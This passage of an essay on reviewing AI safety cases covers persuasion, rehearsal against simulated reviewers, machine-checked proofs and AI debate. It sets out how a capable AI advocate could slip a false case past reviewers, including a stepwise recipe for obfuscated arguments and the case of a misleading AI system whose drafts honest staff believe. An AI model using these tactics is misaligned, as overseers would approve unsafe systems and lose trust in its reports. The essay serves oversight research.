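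There is some evidence on persuasion in high-stakes technical judgments, but it concerns persuading AI models. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that a plausible clinical opinion, invented to support a wrong answer, could make a model abandon a correct answer. Models also gave more weight to a physician described as having a better track record, although they never saw the earlier cases. Making AI reviewers harder to persuade would not solve the problem, since they also need to accept corrections when they are wrong.

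### Fluent writing as a sign of care

Readers used to be able to learn something about an author from a clear, specific document, because it took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s how effort can signal ability. If a task is easier for able people, they will do more of it, so an employer can learn something about their ability even if the task itself is useless.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether AI has made this signal unreliable, using applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools became common, a well-tailored application improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools became common, employers gave it much less weight,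 and it no longer predicted completion. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that AI had made cover letters less informative, but found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often employers and workers matched.

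Scientific writing shows a similar change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and used software to guess from the abstracts which authors had used AI. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely than simpler ones to reach a journal or conference if written without AI, but less likely than simpler ones if AI-assisted. The pattern also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

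Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But they measured weakness by the verdicts of referees and editors, so the language can't have misled those reviewers very much. Referees may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI. The data end in June 2024, when models wrote in a more recognisable style than they do now.

Safety reviewers have relied on signals like this too. They could recognize NASA's weak hazard reports by words like "believed", but an AI system could easily replace those with a page of specific, confident engineering prose. Reviewers now need signs of care that still take effort to produce, such as complete test logs or an engineer who can explain the argument without help from a model. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors who can no longer judge by the writing may rely more on an author's reputation and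 institution. If safety reviewers do the same, AI drafting will make the developer's name more influential while making the document harder to judge.

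## Whether these restrictions would hold against an AI system more capable than its reviewers

AI systems may soon know more about the models under review than any reviewer does. A sceptic could argue that no rule about form will protect reviewers from an advocate like that, because the advocate still chooses what to include and how to present it. A more capable advocate can fit those choices to any format it knows in advance, and reviewers can't check enough of the submission to find what is wrong with it. Approval would then depend on the advocate's skill rather than the system's safety.

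### Two cases in one template

Suppose one AI system drafts safety cases for two invented models, Larch, which is safe, and Alder, which isn't. Both cases use the same template, and each has 1,000 steps that must all hold for the conclusion to follow. Every step in Larch's case holds, but one in Alder's is false.

Both safety cases have the same headings, length and tone, and the quality of the writing is a poor clue to which one is honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but can write better and more elaborate arguments when they argue against it. A reviewer who rewards thoroughness might therefore prefer Alder's case.

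The flawed written case differs from a sound one only in its single false step. A reviewer with time to check 50 of the 1,000 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the reviewer started out 50 percent confident that the case was sound, finding no errors in those 50 steps would raise that to 51 percent.

Reviewers have better options than restricting the document's form. They could rerun the tests on both models, read the raw logs, or pay someone to look for the flaw.

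### Reviewers near the threshold

The sceptic is right that persuasion survives these restrictions. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor sways a perfectly rational judge just by choosing what to investigate. Penalising false claims doesn't prevent persuasion either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when a judge can penalise inaccurate claims, a debater can win while slanting its claims slightly to convey something the judge wasn't asked to decide. A small slant doesn't change who wins, but the information it carries builds up from round to round. An advocate for Larch could similarly win a deserved approval while giving reviewers an unearned good opinion of the developer's next model.

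Weaker persuasion can still influence reviewers. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, a fixed text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. How much that reduction helps depends on how close reviewers are to changing their decision.

Suppose reviewers score a safety case out of 100 and approve it at 70 or more. Their scores for the same false case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a restriction on form lowers every score by 5 points.

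| Average score for the false case | Approvals without the restriction | Approvals with it |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 34% | 8% |
| 75 | 84% | 50% |
| 85 | 99.9% | 98% |

A restriction on persuasion prevents most wrong approvals when the advocate is barely persuasive enough to get a false case approved without it, and almost none when the advocate is far more persuasive than that. This is a reason to use restrictions now, but also to expect them to stop working as AI systems become more persuasive. Nobody knows how persuasive a future system could make a false case.

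The restriction can also hurt honest developers. If it lowers a true case's average score from 75 to 70, the approval rate for that case falls from 84 to 50 percent as well. The restriction improves decisions only if false cases depend more than true ones on what it removes.

### Practice and resubmission

An advocate usually needs practice to fit an argument to a format, because it has to learn what reviewers will accept. Reviewers can limit that practice.

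Suppose a false case has a 5 percent chance of passing each time a developer submits it. Over 20 tries, it has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^20). Suppose also that a true case passes 80 percent of the time and that half of all cases are true. If each developer gets one try, 94 percent of the approved cases will be true. If each gets 20, nearly every true case will pass, but so will most of the false ones, and the share of approved cases that are true will fall to 61 percent.

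The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. That is roughly right if new reviewers see the case each time, but too pessimistic if the same people remember why they rejected it. A developer that can choose among several assessors can make nearly independent attempts.

A ban on resubmission would be too strict, since honest developers need to fix their mistakes. Anthropic's report, for example, improved after METR objected to parts of it. A better rule would allow a second submission only with new evidence or a change to the system, and would require the developer to attach every earlier version and explain why reviewers rejected it.

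Private rehearsal is harder to limit. A developer could build a simulated reviewer from METR's published reviews and try hundreds of drafts on it before submitting anything. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested a similar process, in which one model criticised fabricated evidence for false claims and another rewrote it in response. After five rounds, the evidence had raised language models' belief in real-world misinformation by an average of 87.3 percent. The study measured only models' beliefs, not people's, but AI systems already review safety cases.

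Reviewers could make rehearsal less useful by deciding what to ask only after the case arrives, or by using an AI reviewer whose model and instructions the developer doesn't know. The advocate would then have to practise on an imperfect copy of the review. A capable enough system might still predict the reviewers' reactions from its general knowledge of people, without any practice. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety reviewers.

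Evidence gathered before a format is set is also hard to tailor to that format. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. If an outsider held dated copies of the test logs from the beginning, the advocate could still choose which ones to emphasise, but couldn't go back and run different tests.

### Proofs that a computer can check

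Practice doesn't help an advocate get a false claim accepted when the format is a machine-checked proof. The advocate writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. The checker accepts only a valid proof, no matter how many drafts the advocate submits, and the advocate's confidence, reputation and prose don't affect the result.

AI has made these proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Nobody could read 13 million lines with the same care, but nobody has to, because a computer checks them.

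Proofs about software are closer to what a safety reviewer needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not establish that the libraries are secure in general, because a program that meets this standard could still send its user's passwords to a stranger.

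In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proved properties instead. The proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do. When proofs took years of expert work, readers could assume that a researcher with a reputation to protect hadn't proved something trivial. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, which makes that assumption much less safe.

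An advocate can still persuade reviewers by choosing what to prove. Translating requirements from plain language into formal statements is a weak point even when everyone is honest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking AI agents' plans, found that these translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. A correct proof of a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the mathematical model in the proof must match the system the developer built.

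Even so, a proof greatly reduces what a reviewer has to judge. To accept the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, but can't be misled by the other 13 million lines.

Larch's developer might be able to prove that the software confining Larch never opens a network connection. Somebody would still have to argue that this makes Larch safe, and a reviewer could object that Larch can do harm through the text it shows to users. Nobody has a formal definition of "no meaningful help with building a biological weapon", so the case would still need an ordinary argument on that point. Proofs will probably replace argument mainly in the parts of a safety case about conventional software, such as sandboxes and access controls.

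### Flaws that nobody can find

Reviewers can't check 1,000 steps by themselves, but AI debate may help them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program. The two sides narrow the dispute until they disagree only about which version of a library is running, which a person can look up without understanding the rest.

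A safety review without an opponent resembles what debate researchers call consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

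There is also some evidence that capable advocates don't overwhelm a judge when they argue against each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges in simulated debates did better as their general ability rose, but greater general ability didn't help the debaters. The experiment assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, though, and two copies of the same model might not.

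Debate has a more basic problem. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated.

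A simple example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show quickly that it has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to deny that it has any. The debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could use that ability to find the factors. If the judge asks about either claim, the dishonest debater can split it into two more in the same way.

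Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They worry more about the physics debates, where the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. They describe a general method for building the dishonest kind:

1. Pick a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
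2. Make sure that the claim would support your answer, and argue that it is true.
3. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong, the author will have plenty of false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false. Skilled questioning draws out what a person knows, and this author doesn't know where the flaw is.

An honest debater with a long argument is in a similar position, because the opponent can always insist that it contains an error somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps can rarely tell whether the argument is honest, since those steps will almost always be correct even in a dishonest one. Reviewers who check only a few steps of Alder's safety case would have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

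Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob gives each a probability of being true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can't reliably show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and she loses on average.

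Bob can also beat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of the smaller claims. Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

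An example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking an argument can require. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and she says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25 percent chance of catching her with one random check and about a 94 percent chance with ten. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues let Bob object that an argument is this fragile, in which case Alice loses.

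The number of attempts Bob needs to catch a lie rises quickly when checking one claim takes another argument of the same kind. With three levels of argument, his chance of catching a lie in one attempt can fall to 1 in 64, and he would need about 190 attempts for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how people reach them.

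Safety cases tend to be fragile in this sense. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a cyberattack safety case with just seven components, all of which had to hold. A reviewer would have to be about 99.3 percent confident in each component to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, particularly in judgments about the future.

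They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If Larch's developer had three, each sufficient on its own and each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in 1,000, provided they fail independently. They may not if one AI system ran the tests behind all of them.

Most of the recent progress on obfuscated arguments is mathematical. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, has written that later experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. Their encouraging results are therefore weak evidence that a capable advocate wouldn't use such arguments.

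### Lost questions and informal pressure

A rule that stops the advocate from replying can also stop reviewers from asking questions, since nobody may answer them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this would remove a useful exchange. In the study, persuaders did better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but only in conversation and only with people who were confident to begin with. When people got a bare hint instead, they were as likely to move from a true belief to a false one as the reverse.

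A safety case contains much more than a hint, so a written-only rule might not remove the whole advantage. Conversation doesn't guarantee that people will reach the truth either. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

The other drawback is that these rules cover only formal submissions. A developer can still call a minister, brief a journalist, offer a reviewer a job, or mention that the launch is days away. Stricter formal rules give advocates more reason to use informal channels, where there may be no record of their arguments.

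Courts generally forbid one side to discuss a case with the judge without the other side present. Safety review would need a similar safeguard, such as a public log of every contact between the developer and anyone involved in the decision. A log wouldn't capture unspoken pressure. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, the model had been on the market for weeks, so everyone knew that a bad enough verdict would raise the question of withdrawing it.

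An AI system's best informal channel to reviewers may be their own use of AI on their laptops. If they ask the model that drafted the safety case to summarise it or suggest questions, they are talking to the case's advocate, and no submission rule covers that conversation. They could use another company's model instead, although it might have similar blind spots.

### Developers and AI systems as advocates

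The same restriction can affect a company's staff and an AI system very differently.

| | Developer's staff | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another draft | Hours or days of work | Almost nothing |
| Reasons not to lie | Law, reputation, conscience | Its training, if that worked |
| Separate questioning | Possible until colleagues compare notes | Possible with identical copies |
| Record of how the case came about | Emails and memories | Complete logs, if the developer keeps and shares them |

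Limits on length and rehearsal matter more for the AI system, because drafting takes it so little effort, while legal penalties are more useful against the staff.

Questioning could work better on an AI system than on a person. Barnes and Christiano noticed that dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question a copy that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute. The debater must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. A reviewer could also question a thousand copies of an AI system, whereas METR managed only one independent interview with an Anthropic employee.

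This remedy may fail against a very capable system, which might predict what its copies would answer and stay consistent with them. It may also fail against an obfuscated argument, because the copies could all honestly reply that they don't know where the flaw is.

The hardest situation for a reviewer may be an honest developer with a misleading AI system. If the system ran the tests and drafted the safety case, the staff may sincerely believe a false conclusion. They would give consistent, honest and wrong answers in interviews, and the threat of prosecution wouldn't make their answers more accurate. Restrictions would have to start inside the company, when the AI system hands its draft to the staff.

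### A combined procedure

Reviewers could combine a written case with questions in four steps:

1. The developer submits a written case in a fixed format, including every test it ran and every earlier version of the case.
2. Each reviewer reads it alone and records a verdict, a level of confidence and the steps that seem weakest.
3. The reviewers compare notes and send written questions. The developer must answer at least one round of follow-ups.
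4. Each reviewer records a second verdict and explains any change.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure, although the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case did something close to the second step.

Separate reading is valuable when a flaw is noticeable. If each of five reviewers has a 30 percent chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one will is 83 percent. If the other four follow the first reviewer's opinion, the chance stays at 30 percent. Separate reading helps less with a hidden flaw. One person who checks 50 random steps of Alder's case has a 5 percent chance of finding the false one, and five people who each do so have a 23 percent chance.

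Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper version based on the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. Language models play the experts, which makes the process easy to repeat. But several runs of one model are much less independent than several people, because they are likely to miss the same things. Barrett and colleagues also want outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

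The advocate can't rehearse for questions it hasn't seen, and the follow-up round gives reviewers a chance to catch a wrong first answer, like Anthropic's answer about training pressure. An AI system may still persuade best in text, so reviewers should limit the length of answers and require each one to cite evidence already in the file or add new evidence.

The two recorded verdicts would also help expose persuasion. If reviewers become more confident after reading answers that contain no new evidence or correction, someone should find out why. But reviewers who have put a verdict in writing may defend it against a good answer, which would hurt honest developers.

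None of this defeats an obfuscated argument unless reviewers may also reject a case for being too fragile to check, as Bob can in Li and colleagues' debate. Larch's 1,000-step case would then fail along with Alder's, and Larch's developer would have to find a sturdier argument or wait. The rule would hold back any safe system that has only fragile arguments in its favour, and nobody knows how many such systems there are.
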